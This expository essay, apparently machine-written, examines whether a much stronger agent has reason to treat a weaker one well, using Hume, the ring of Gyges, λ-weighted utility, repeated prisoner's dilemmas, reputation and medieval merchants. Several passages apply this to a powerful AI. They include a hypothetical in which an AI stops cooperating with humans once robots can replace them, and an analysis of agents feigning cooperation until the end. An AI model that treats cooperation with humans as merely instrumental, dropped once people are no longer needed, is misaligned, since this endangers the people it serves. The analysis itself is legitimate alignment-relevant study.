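# Instrumental cooperation and terminal concern for others when power is unequal

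## Cooperating because it pays and caring for its own sake

An agent may treat another well because doing so serves its own goals, or because it cares how the other fares. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied the difference, mostly among parties who need and can hurt one another. The difference matters most when one side is so strong that the other can neither help nor harm it. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the problem because a sufficiently capable AI might one day be that much stronger than humans.

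In the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. He argued that the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice in the strict sense would not constrain us. They could hold no property against us and would have to hand over whatever we wanted, so only our compassion and kindness would hold us back.

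The answer follows from Hume's view that rules of property and promising exist because keeping them is useful. He argued for this by considering circumstances in which the rules would serve no purpose. People don't divide up the air, because there is enough of it, and survivors of a shipwreck will grab a plank regardless of who owned it. The rules would never arise between us and the weaker creatures, because we would suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them.

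Hume thought the case was real. He wrote that humans were plainly in this position with regard to animals, and that Europeans had imagined themselves in the same position toward the people they called Indians and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The words "even of humanity" are awkward for his own answer. If only kindness restrains the strong, the weak depend heavily on how often it does so, and here Hume reports that it failed.

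### Two motives and one formula

*Instrumental cooperation* means helping others, or not harming them, because it serves one's own goals. *Terminal concern* means valuing others' welfare for its own sake.

The two definitions rest on a more general distinction between instrumental and ultimate desires, which John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best one is on Main Street will want to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental because it depends on the desire for espresso and the belief about where the best one is, and it goes away if the belief does. Some desires must be ultimate, since otherwise the chain of desires would never end. Terminal concern is an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare.

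A simple formula captures how strong it is:

U = own payoff + λ × the other's welfare

The agent tries to maximize U, and λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to the other's welfare. The agent is indifferent to the other at λ = 0, values the other's welfare as much as its own at λ = 1, and is malicious when λ is below zero. The formula assumes that both parties' welfare can be measured in the same unit, which is a large assumption that the numbers below take as given. Hume considered the case of λ = 1 when he imagined a society where every man cares as much for his fellows' interest as for his own. He thought promises would be pointless there, because anyone would do me a service unasked unless it hurt him more than it helped me.

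Suppose a landowner has an orchard, and a beekeeper lives on a strip of land at its edge. The orchard is worth 8 to him if it is pollinated and 0 if it isn't. If he evicts her, he can plough the strip, which is worth 5 to him. Staying is worth 10 to her, and eviction leaves her with 0. Then the landowner gets a free machine that can pollinate the orchard in place of her bees.

| | Landowner with λ = 0 | Landowner with λ = 0.6 |
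|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | Keep her: 8. Evict her: 5. He keeps her. | Keep her: 8 + 6 = 14. Evict her: 5. He keeps her. |
| After the machine | Keep her: 8. Evict her: 5 + 8 = 13. He evicts her. | Keep her: 8 + 6 = 14. Evict her: 13. He keeps her. |

The beekeeper is as good at her job as ever, but the landowner's outside option, meaning what he gets if he stops dealing with her, has improved. Without her, his orchard would have been barren until the machine arrived, but now it would produce a full crop. Before then, an observer could not have told the two landowners apart.

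A landowner with λ = 0.2 also evicts her, by 13 to 10, because he cares about her too little. Once she is of no use to him, he spares her only if λ is larger than his gain from eviction divided by her loss, here 5/10. If the strip were worth 0.01 to him instead of 5, any λ above 0.001 would save her. So to predict whether an agent will spare someone, we need to know what it would give up by doing so, as well as whether it cares.

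The caring landowner has both motives at once before the machine arrives, as do most people most of the time. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, gives the example of a driver who slows down near playing children both because she does not want to hurt them and because she does not want a conviction for reckless driving. Kraut also describes a man who never does anything unless it is best for himself, but who may still be partly moved, on each occasion, by the good he does to others. In terms of λ, that man's concern only decides between options that are equally good for him, so he protects a weaker party only when doing so is no worse for him.

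### The ring of Gyges

The machine in the example removes the other party's usefulness, whereas Plato proposed removing the risk that anyone will notice. In the second book of *The Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates what sort of good justice is. He says we want some things for themselves, such as harmless pleasures, and put up with others, such as medical treatment, only for their results. Most people, he says, would put justice in the second group.

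Glaucon illustrates this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who found a gold ring that made him invisible when he turned it inwards on his finger. Gyges used it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon predicts that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would do the same things, since no one would keep his hands off other people's goods if he could safely walk out of the market with them. He then proposes a harsher test, in which the just man has a lifelong reputation for injustice and suffers all the punishments that go with it, to see whether he stays just. Otherwise, he argues, we cannot know whether the man loves justice or the honours that come with seeming just.

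Glaucon says that he does not hold this view himself and wants to hear Socrates refute it. Like the landowner's machine, his thought experiment removes an instrumental reason for behaving well to see whether the behaviour continues. He predicts that nobody would keep behaving well, but his only evidence is what everyone supposedly believes at heart. Experimenters have since observed what people do when the other person cannot respond.

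Passing the test doesn't prove that someone cares about others. A person who leaves the market stalls alone while invisible may care about the stallholders, or may think that theft is wrong and not care about them at all. Either motive would satisfy Glaucon, who was asking about justice, but the difference can matter to the stallholders.

### What terminal concern is not

Kraut distinguishes concern from duty. If I return a borrowed book on the day I promised, my motive may be simply to keep my word, but if I give you a book because I think you will enjoy it, I am acting for your good. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in an essay on altruism, illustrates the difference with two characters. Joe would never violate anyone's rights but takes no interest in how anyone is doing, while Jane wants the poor to eat and would happily use other people's money to feed them. As landowners, Joe would respect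 the beekeeper's right to the strip, if his rules give her one, but leave her to starve on it, and Jane might turn her out to make room for three hungry families. Doris and colleagues point out that a desire to do one's duty or obey God can be ultimate without being either selfish or a desire for anyone's welfare, so an agent can have λ = 0 and still not be an egoist.

Another self-interested motive for helping is the wish to feel generous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* uses the case of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning building. A psychological egoist, who thinks all motivation is ultimately self-interested, would say that she wanted to feel like a hero or to escape reproach. One argument for this view treats every desire as a kind of hunger: we want food for the satisfaction of having eaten, so we must want other people's happiness for the satisfaction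 it gives us. Kraut replies with the example of a parent who provides for her children's prosperity long after her own death. She knows she will never feel satisfaction at that prosperity, so the satisfaction cannot be her aim. This seems enough to defeat the hunger argument, but it does not show how common such desires are, and psychologists still disagree about the experiments.

The difference is in what would satisfy the agent. A landowner who wants to feel kind can evict the beekeeper and be happy with a forged letter saying she is thriving elsewhere, but one who cares about her would want to know whether the letter was true.

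Liking to have someone around is different both from cooperating with them because it is useful and from caring about them for their own sake. Kraut imagines a devotee of *Ulysses* who wants the novel to have readers in every generation, because the book deserves them. He needs the readers to exist but does not much care how their lives go. Joe Carlsmith (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay about humans and AI systems with different values. (Clippy is a standard example of an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips.) For Carlsmith, niceness means giving the preferences of others some weight of their own, so that their not wanting to die is already a reason not to kill them. Preferring the world to contain a certain pattern, even a pleasant one, is not niceness in this sense. A landowner who simply enjoys the sight of beehives would keep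 the beekeeper from leaving when she wanted to go, and would replace her if he found a more picturesque beekeeper.

Altruism in the biologists' sense requires no motive. Samir Okasha explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* that an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour raises others' expected number of offspring and lowers its own. Vervet monkeys that give alarm calls qualify, and so do sterile worker ants, which presumably have no intentions. A mother who wants her child to flourish for the child's own sake has terminal concern, but helping the child usually increases her own fitness, so biologists would not call the help altruistic.

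How a desire arose is a separate question from what it is a desire for. According to Doris and colleagues, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz hold that an animal can learn an ultimate desire for another's welfare through ordinary rewards. They see a taint of egoism in such a desire but still count it as altruism, of a kind they call "non-classical". This matters for the weaker party because an ultimate desire may persist after the rewards stop.

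### Three quantities of power

"Power" is too coarse a word for what separates Hume's creatures from an ordinary trading partner. Relations of asymmetric power, in which one party needs the other less, can harm it more or can take what it has, involve three quantities:

- *need* (n): how much better the stronger party does by dealing with the weaker one than by taking its outside option;
- *exposure* (r): how much the weaker party, or anyone acting for it, can make the stronger one pay in retaliation;
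- *ability to take* (t): how much the stronger party can get by simply seizing what the other has.

If w is the welfare that the weaker party would lose, the stronger one leaves it alone when

λ × w > t − r − n

Before the machine, the landowner's n was 8, t was 5 and r was 0. The right-hand side was therefore −3, so even an indifferent landowner would have kept the beekeeper. The machine reduced n to 0, which raised the right-hand side to 5. If she had been able to do 6 worth of damage to the orchard in revenge, r would have been 6 and the right-hand side −1, so an indifferent landowner would still have let her stay.

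Hume's weaker creatures cannot retaliate or keep anything from us, so r is zero and t is everything they own. He says less about need. We might badly want their labour, but we could command it because they must obey. The stronger party's need protects the weaker party only when it is for something that force cannot get. Hume treats the absence of need separately, imagining a being who has every faculty required to survive and reproduce alone. He concludes that such a being would put himself before every other being on every occasion, as far as his power allowed.

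The ring of Gyges eliminates its wearer's exposure and increases his ability to take from others. Glaucon's account of how justice began also depends on these two factors. He says that people who have both inflicted and suffered injustice, and cannot inflict it without suffering it, agree to end both. In his view, anyone strong enough to do without the agreement would be mad to accept it.

Hume says that men acting together have had enough bodily force in every country to keep women in subjection, yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and win a share of society's rights. He attributes this to women's charm and persuasion. Although that explanation is incomplete, his example still shows that "the stronger party" may be many parties, some of whom may need or love someone the group as a whole could safely rob.

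If one agent holds all the power, n and r are both zero and only t remains on the right-hand side. An agent with λ = 0 then takes whatever is worth taking, unless something outside the formula stops it. That could be a rule it follows for the rule's own sake, or a settled disposition to keep agreements, which David Gauthier thought a self-interested agent could have reason to adopt.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

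Indifferent agents can leave each other worse off even when neither is stronger. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A cares only about A's own payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, so game theorists call it A's *dominant* choice. B reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

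Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise his payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Promising beforehand to cooperate would not help, since each player would still gain by breaking the promise. Repeated play can change the result, because defecting in one round may lower a player's payoffs in later rounds.

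Terminal concern can change the result even if A and B never interact again. Against a cooperator, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 2 and raises B's by 3, so A cooperates if λ, the weight A gives B's payoff, is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating lowers A's payoff by only 1 and raises B's by 4, so a λ above 1/4 is enough. Defection therefore stays dominant below 1/4, and cooperation is dominant above 2/3. Between those values, A defects against a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, because A gives up less and B gains more when B defects.

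Evolution, however, does not favor concern for others as such. Okasha describes a biological version in which the payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0 are numbers of offspring. If organisms meet at random and a share p of them are altruists, a selfish organism averages 5 + 15p offspring and an altruist 11p, so the selfish type always does better. Altruists can spread only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance.

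The dilemma still assumes that each player can hurt the other, which Hume's creatures cannot do. When the weaker side cannot hurt the stronger, the stronger side faces a decision rather than a game, as the landowner does.

Carlsmith notes that the practical benefits of tolerance and secure boundaries often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power. Humans and a powerful AI might not, although he thinks there may well be important stages before AI becomes that powerful when they still do. After those stages, humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures. Would anything other than the AI's terminal concern then protect them, and what could give an AI such concern?

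## Repeated play between unequal parties

If A and B expect to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, an agent indifferent to the other's payoffs has reason to cooperate only if its own later payoffs matter enough to it. Economists measure how much they matter with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Impatience and the chance that the game will stop both lower δ. If a perfectly patient agent thinks each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, its δ is 0.9.

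### The condition for cooperation

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (for defecting against a cooperator), R (for mutual cooperation), P (for mutual defection) and S (for cooperating against a defector). In the example these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both players use a strategy called Grim, cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

If A always cooperates, A gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If A defects, A gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

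δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which here is 2/4, or 0.5. The same condition can be written as

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is what A gains once by defecting. The right side is what A loses in each later round, multiplied by a factor that adds up all the later rounds. This factor is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9.

No other punishment would sustain cooperation at a lower δ than grim does, because permanent defection is the worst that B can do to A. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) defines a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff that others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's reservation value is 1, its payoff from defecting against a defector. No equilibrium can leave A with less on average, because A can secure that much whatever B does.

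The folk theorem is roughly the converse. If the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than its reservation value can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this holds in two-player games even if threats must be credible, meaning that a player would want to carry out the punishment when the time comes.

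The theorem permits very unequal outcomes. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in slightly fewer than two rounds out of three. A then averages almost 4.33 per round and B barely more than 1, and this pattern can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium as well. Repetition therefore makes fair cooperation possible without making it likely, and it guarantees the weaker player only what that player could get without cooperation.

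### When the stronger player can do without the other

Now let A be the stronger player, and raise only what A gets after cooperation breaks down. B's payoffs stay as they were.

| A's payoff after a breakdown | A's loss per round of breakdown | δ that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | no δ below 1 is enough |

The middle column is R − P, which is A's need for B per round. Patience multiplies this need. With a δ of 0.999 the multiplier is 999, so a need of about 0.002 would outweigh the gain of 2 from defecting. This counts in favour of instrumental cooperation, because a very patient agent doesn't have to need others much in order to cooperate. But when the need is zero, multiplying it still gives zero, and this is the formal sense in which cooperation lapses once the other is no longer needed. B can't prevent this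 by being more patient or more reliable, because B's own threshold is still 0.5 and A's is the one that can't be met.

If the temptation T increases from 5 to 50 and A still gets 1 after a breakdown, the threshold rises to 0.96. A patient enough A still cooperates, because the losses in every later round outweigh the one-time gain. But if A can live off what it seized, its payoff after a breakdown increases too.

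Terminal concern can lead A to cooperate when self-interest doesn't, and it can be weaker than in a single game. Suppose A gets 3 in each round after cooperation breaks down, δ is 0.9, and A gives weight λ to B's payoff. A's immediate gain from defecting is 2 − 3λ, because B loses 3. Defecting then reduces A's payoff by 2λ in each later round, because B gets 1 instead of 3. With discounting, these later losses total 9 × 2λ, or 18λ, so A cooperates if λ is at least 2/21, or about 0.1. In the one-shot game, A needed a λ above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator.

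So far A's strength has been fixed. Suppose instead that A needs B today, with the original payoffs, but has a chance h after each round of becoming independent. Suppose also that once A is independent, its payoff will be the same however it has treated B. That part of the future then drops out of A's comparison, since it is equally good either way, and A weighs only the futures in which it still depends on B. The condition becomes

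δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5

With a δ of 0.9 and an h of 0.1, the left side is 0.81 and cooperation can continue. With an h of 0.5, it is 0.45 and cooperation breaks in the first round, before A becomes independent, even though A can expect to go on needing B for a while. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations would be in this position if it thought robots might soon take over the work. If A is already half-independent and gets 2.5 after a breakdown, even an h of 0.12 is enough to break cooperation.

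The weak step is assuming that A's later payoff doesn't depend on its record. If others would remember how A treated B and could punish A for it, cooperation could survive a larger h. B may also want to bargain, or fight, while A still needs it.

### A known last round

If both players know when the game will end, the argument for cooperating fails in every round, starting with the last. Say there are 100 rounds. Both players defect in round 100, as they would in a single game, because no round follows it. In round 99, both know they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later benefit and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. This way of solving a game, from its last move to its first, is called backward induction. A date on which A will certainly stop needing B has the same effect as a last round.

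The argument requires the game's length to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this assumption is enough to make cooperation possible again. Players can also cooperate when the length is hidden altogether. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report that language models cooperated about nine times in ten throughout 15 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, when they didn't know when the game would end.

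Doubt about the other player can also restore cooperation, even if the game's length is common knowledge. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, supposed that B sees a small chance that A plays Tit-for-Tat without calculating, cooperating first and then copying B's last move. If A does calculate, A still has a reason to imitate Tit-for-Tat, because the first time A departs from it, B learns that A is calculating and both defect for the rest of the game. As long as A keeps up the imitation, B has a reason to cooperate too, since B risks one bad round and stands to gain many good ones.

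Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on B's initial doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10% chance that A is a Tit-for-Tat player, their formula implies that a calculating A plays Tit-for-Tat for certain as long as more than 62 rounds remain, which is more than 900 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose, and in one of their examples they expect defection only in the final round.

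A real Tit-for-Tat player and an imitator behave identically until the end is near, so B learns nothing from A's good behaviour before then. The landowners with λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 were just as hard to tell apart before the machine arrived. Kreps and colleagues also found that B doesn't have to be fooled. If B knows that A is calculating, but A isn't sure that B knows, A keeps pretending to be a Tit-for-Tat player and B pretends to believe it, because both do better that way.

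How much this helps the weaker party depends on what the doubt is about. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a modeller can obtain any of the payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game by choosing what kind of irrational player the other might be. B gets good terms if it suspects that A might be a Tit-for-Tat player, but could get bad ones if it suspects that A might be a stubborn bully.

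Kreps and colleagues also considered a case closer to concern, in which a player might "enjoy" cooperating with someone who cooperates back. If each player thinks the other might be like this, cooperation until near the end is one possible equilibrium, but it is no longer guaranteed. If only one player might be like this and everyone knows the other is not, both defect throughout. The ordinary player will defect in the last round, so the other has no mutual cooperation to enjoy and defects too. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

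In all these models, A puts on an act because B's cooperation is worth having. If A gets 3 after a breakdown, it has no reason to put on the act.

### What people do when they know the end

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Every game lasted four rounds in some sessions and eight in others, and the students knew which. Mutual cooperation gave each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a student who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the partner got 22. In the "difficult" version, the defector got 87 and the partner 5. If the game were endless, sustaining cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.5 in the easy version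 and 0.75 in the difficult one.

| Version and length | Belief needed | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 | Cooperation in first round, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

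Suppose a player thinks the partner will either play Grim or always defect. "Belief needed" is the lowest probability the player can assign to Grim for playing Grim to do as well as always defecting. The payoffs and the number of rounds determine this probability.

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, which is badly wrong for the start of a game. Embrey and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. They gave the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game the same value in the belief column, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. Cooperation depended on how much there was to gain from it relative to the risk, not on how many rounds people had to reason back through.

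With experience, students came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, cooperating with a cooperator up to some round and defecting from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. So people learn in the direction backward induction predicts, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could still be above 80% after 1,000 games, but in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%. Nachbar (1989) simulated evolving strategies in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* and similarly found that cooperation could flourish for a long time but eventually died out.

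The evidence for Kreps and colleagues' explanation is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor. In their ten-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only a little faster, so a few stubborn cooperators can't have been sustaining the others' cooperation.

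Students had no instrumental reason to cooperate in the last round, and only 3 or 4% of experienced students did. This is weaker evidence than it seems that almost nobody cared about the partner. In the easy version, cooperating with a cooperator in the last round costs 12 and gives the partner 29, so a student would need a λ above 0.41 to do it. If the student expected the partner to defect, which was a safe assumption by then, λ would have to be above 0.7. A student who valued a stranger's money at a third of their own would therefore have defected like everyone else. Embrey and colleagues mention two experiments by other researchers designed to separate strategic cooperation from reciprocity, and both found mainly strategic motives.

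### Cooperation on unequal terms

When A gets 3 after a breakdown, A has no reason to keep cooperating equally, but may still have reason to cooperate unequally. Suppose B cooperates in every round and A cooperates in every other round. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5, so both do better than with no deal, and with a δ of 0.9 neither gains by breaking it. In effect, B gives A a larger share to keep A cooperating. Such deals remain possible until A can get 4.33 without B, since that is the most B can give A without ending up worse off than with no deal. As A grows more independent, B's terms can therefore get worse long before cooperation ends.

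A player doesn't need to be stronger to demand such terms. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that force a fixed, unfair relation between the two players' scores whatever the other player does. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy has A look only at the last round and cooperate with these probabilities:

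| Last round | A cooperates with probability | Change from A's last move | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the probability that A cooperates next, minus 1 if A has just cooperated. Over a long game it must average zero, because A can't keep switching from cooperation to defection more often than it switches back. The last column is 26 times the third in every row, so it must average zero too. A's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times B's, whatever B does.

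B can only change the size of both gains. If B always defects, both players average 1. If B always cooperates, A averages 3.73 and B averages 1.91, the most B can get. An opponent that only adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up always cooperating, so Press and Dyson conclude that its best response is to accede to the extortion.

But B can refuse, in which case A loses 2.73 a round and B loses only 0.91. If A expects B to keep refusing, A should offer better terms, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues for "unbending" strategies along these lines. Extortion also does badly against itself, since two players using the strategy above end up defecting forever. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, later work found that extortionate strategies do not take over evolving populations. All of this assumes that A needs the deal. The more A can get without B, the less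 A loses when B refuses, so a strong A can threaten to walk away when an equal could not.

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied how unequal players can be and still cooperate. In their game, each player receives some tokens every round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity and splits the pot equally among the players. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.8 tokens to each player. Each player therefore earns more by keeping a token, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does.

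Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation is possible only if, for every player, δ times what the player gets from the others' contributions is at least the net cost of the player's own contribution. When two players both have a productivity of 1.6, this means that 0.8δ times the poorer player's tokens must be at least 0.2 times the richer player's. If the richer player has at least four times as many tokens, no δ below 1 is enough. The exact limit varies with the productivities, but Hauser and colleagues showed that cooperation is always impossible once one player holds too large a share.

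They then recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them. Each pair played at least 20 rounds. From the 20th round on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. The lowest δ in the table follows from their condition.

| Treatment | Tokens (A, B) | Productivity (A, B) | Lowest δ for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 |
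| Unequal tokens | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none below 1 |

Cooperation broke down quickly in the misaligned pairs. Aligned pairs contributed a much larger share of their tokens and earned the highest surplus of all five groups. The game's design explains part of the higher surplus, because full contributions would have raised an aligned pair's total by 75% and a misaligned pair's by only 45%, but it doesn't explain the difference in contributions. In the aligned pairs, most of the richer players matched the share that the poorer partner gave. In the misaligned pairs, the richer player often matched only the number of tokens, and so gave a third as large a share as the poorer partner.

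Inequality does not by itself destroy cooperation, and a rich player who is also productive can be a good partner. With a productivity of 1.9, each token such a player contributes adds 1.9 tokens to the pot. The player gets back 0.95 and loses only 0.05, so even a poor partner's contribution makes up for the loss. The partner gets the other 0.95 because the experimenter splits the pot in half. The players in this experiment could not seize each other's tokens or keep each other away from the pot, as a much stronger party often can.

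## Reputation and punishment by third parties

Threatening to stop cooperating protects a weaker party only if the stronger party would miss its cooperation. But a stronger party, A, may have reason to help a weaker party, B, who can never repay it, if a third party, C, could see or hear of the help and later help A. This is called *indirect reciprocity*.

### When a good name pays

The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled reputation as a score. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains, a person's score rises by one point when they help someone and falls by one when they refuse, and people help only those with a positive score.

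A simpler version gives an exact condition. When one person helps another, the helper loses c and the recipient gains b, which is larger than c. Everyone gives and needs help equally often, and nobody meets the same partner twice, so nobody can repay or punish a partner directly. People help a partner unless they know that the partner refuses to help others, and q is the chance that they know a given partner's record.

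A helper in this community pays c and receives b each round. A refuser pays nothing but gets help only from people who don't know his record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping therefore pays better when b − c > (1 − q)b, or

q > c/b

The same condition follows from the payoff table for indirect reciprocity in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*.

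Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski ran an experiment with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4, and could first see how often that student had given to others. The ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, was therefore 0.5. With these payoffs, if three in four people know a person's record, a helper nets 2 francs a round and a refuser 1. If only one in four knows it, the refuser nets 3. The records in the experiment were public, so q, the probability of knowing someone's record, was 1. Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, cite the experiment as evidence that humans cooperate in this way.

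Universal refusal is also stable, because a lone helper among refusers loses c whenever it doesn't know its partner's record, and nobody helps it in return.

The model also implicitly assumes equal power, because it uses b both for what B gains from A's help and for what A gains when others help A. Only A's own gain affects its decision. Suppose A is strong enough to need help only once for every four times it gives it. With the Swiss numbers, a perfect reputation then brings A 1 franc for every 2 it spends, so A loses money by helping even if everyone is watching, however much B stands to lose.

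Communities also disagree about which actions should harm a person's reputation. Under Nowak and Sigmund's scoring, someone loses a point for refusing to help a person known for refusing others, while other rules would excuse that refusal. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* describes such norms as largely specific to a culture. If a community's norm ignores how members treat outsiders, a member who mistreats them can keep a good reputation even when everyone in the community knows about it.

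### Enforcement by a whole community

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if people know only what has happened to them. The threat of contagion, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe in *Sustaining Cooperation* as the spread of uncooperative behaviour after someone deviates, deters cheating. If A cheats B, B cheats its next partner, who cheats the next, until the cheating reaches A.

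This punishment is crude because it falls on many innocent people first. It can also be slow, because the number of people who have stopped cooperating can at most double each round. In a community of 1,000, it takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone. Contagion also starts only if the victim's defection hurts someone, so Hume's weaker creatures could stop cooperating with everybody without starting it.

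Kandori's other result uses labels instead of contagion. If everyone carries a label, such as good or bad standing, and the community updates it by a fixed rule, patient players can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. But someone has to keep the labels accurate. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that it would be impractical for traders in a large community to be perfectly informed about one another, but that institutions such as the private judges of medieval commerce could make reputation work with far less information. Such a judge raises q in the formula above.

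### Merchants and rulers

Medieval rulers had soldiers, and foreign merchants could expect little help from home. If a ruler seized a merchant's goods, the merchant could refuse to come back. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast 1994) explains why this wasn't enough to deter rulers. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, gives the model and the history at length.

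Their explanation depends on how little one merchant matters to a busy market. Suppose x merchants bring trade worth x(2,000 − x) a year, which peaks at 1,000,000 when 1,000 merchants come. The ruler collects 10% in tax and spends 5% on protecting the merchants and their goods. The average merchant's trade is worth 1,000, so leaving one merchant unprotected saves the ruler 50. If that merchant never returns, total trade falls by only 1, because the others pick up nearly all his business. With a δ of 0.9, the ruler's later losses are:

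| Who stays away afterwards | Ruler's gain from cheating one merchant | Ruler's later loss |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 50 | 0.45 |
| The victim and nine others | 50 | 45 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 50 | 450,000 |

Greif and colleagues considered merchants who are each a vanishingly small part of the trade. They proved that when trade is at its most valuable level, no discount factor δ below 1 will keep the ruler honest if only the merchants he cheats stay away. The same is true if the number who hear of the cheating and stay away is only proportional to the number cheated.

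A boycott by all merchants would restrain the ruler, but some tend to break it. As merchants leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the ruler, who then has good reason to treat him well. In the example, up to 941 merchants could safely return, each protected only by his own threat to leave. The partial boycott would then cost the ruler about 1,570, less than the 1,600 he could save by cheating 32 merchants at once.

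The city of Bruges learned which groups of foreign merchants were strong and which were weak. In 1280 the German merchants and most of the other foreign traders moved their business elsewhere in protest at abuses, and after two years of negotiation Bruges made a new agreement with them. It then respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but ignored its promises to the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges could bind only the merchants who were there, so the city had little to fear from it.

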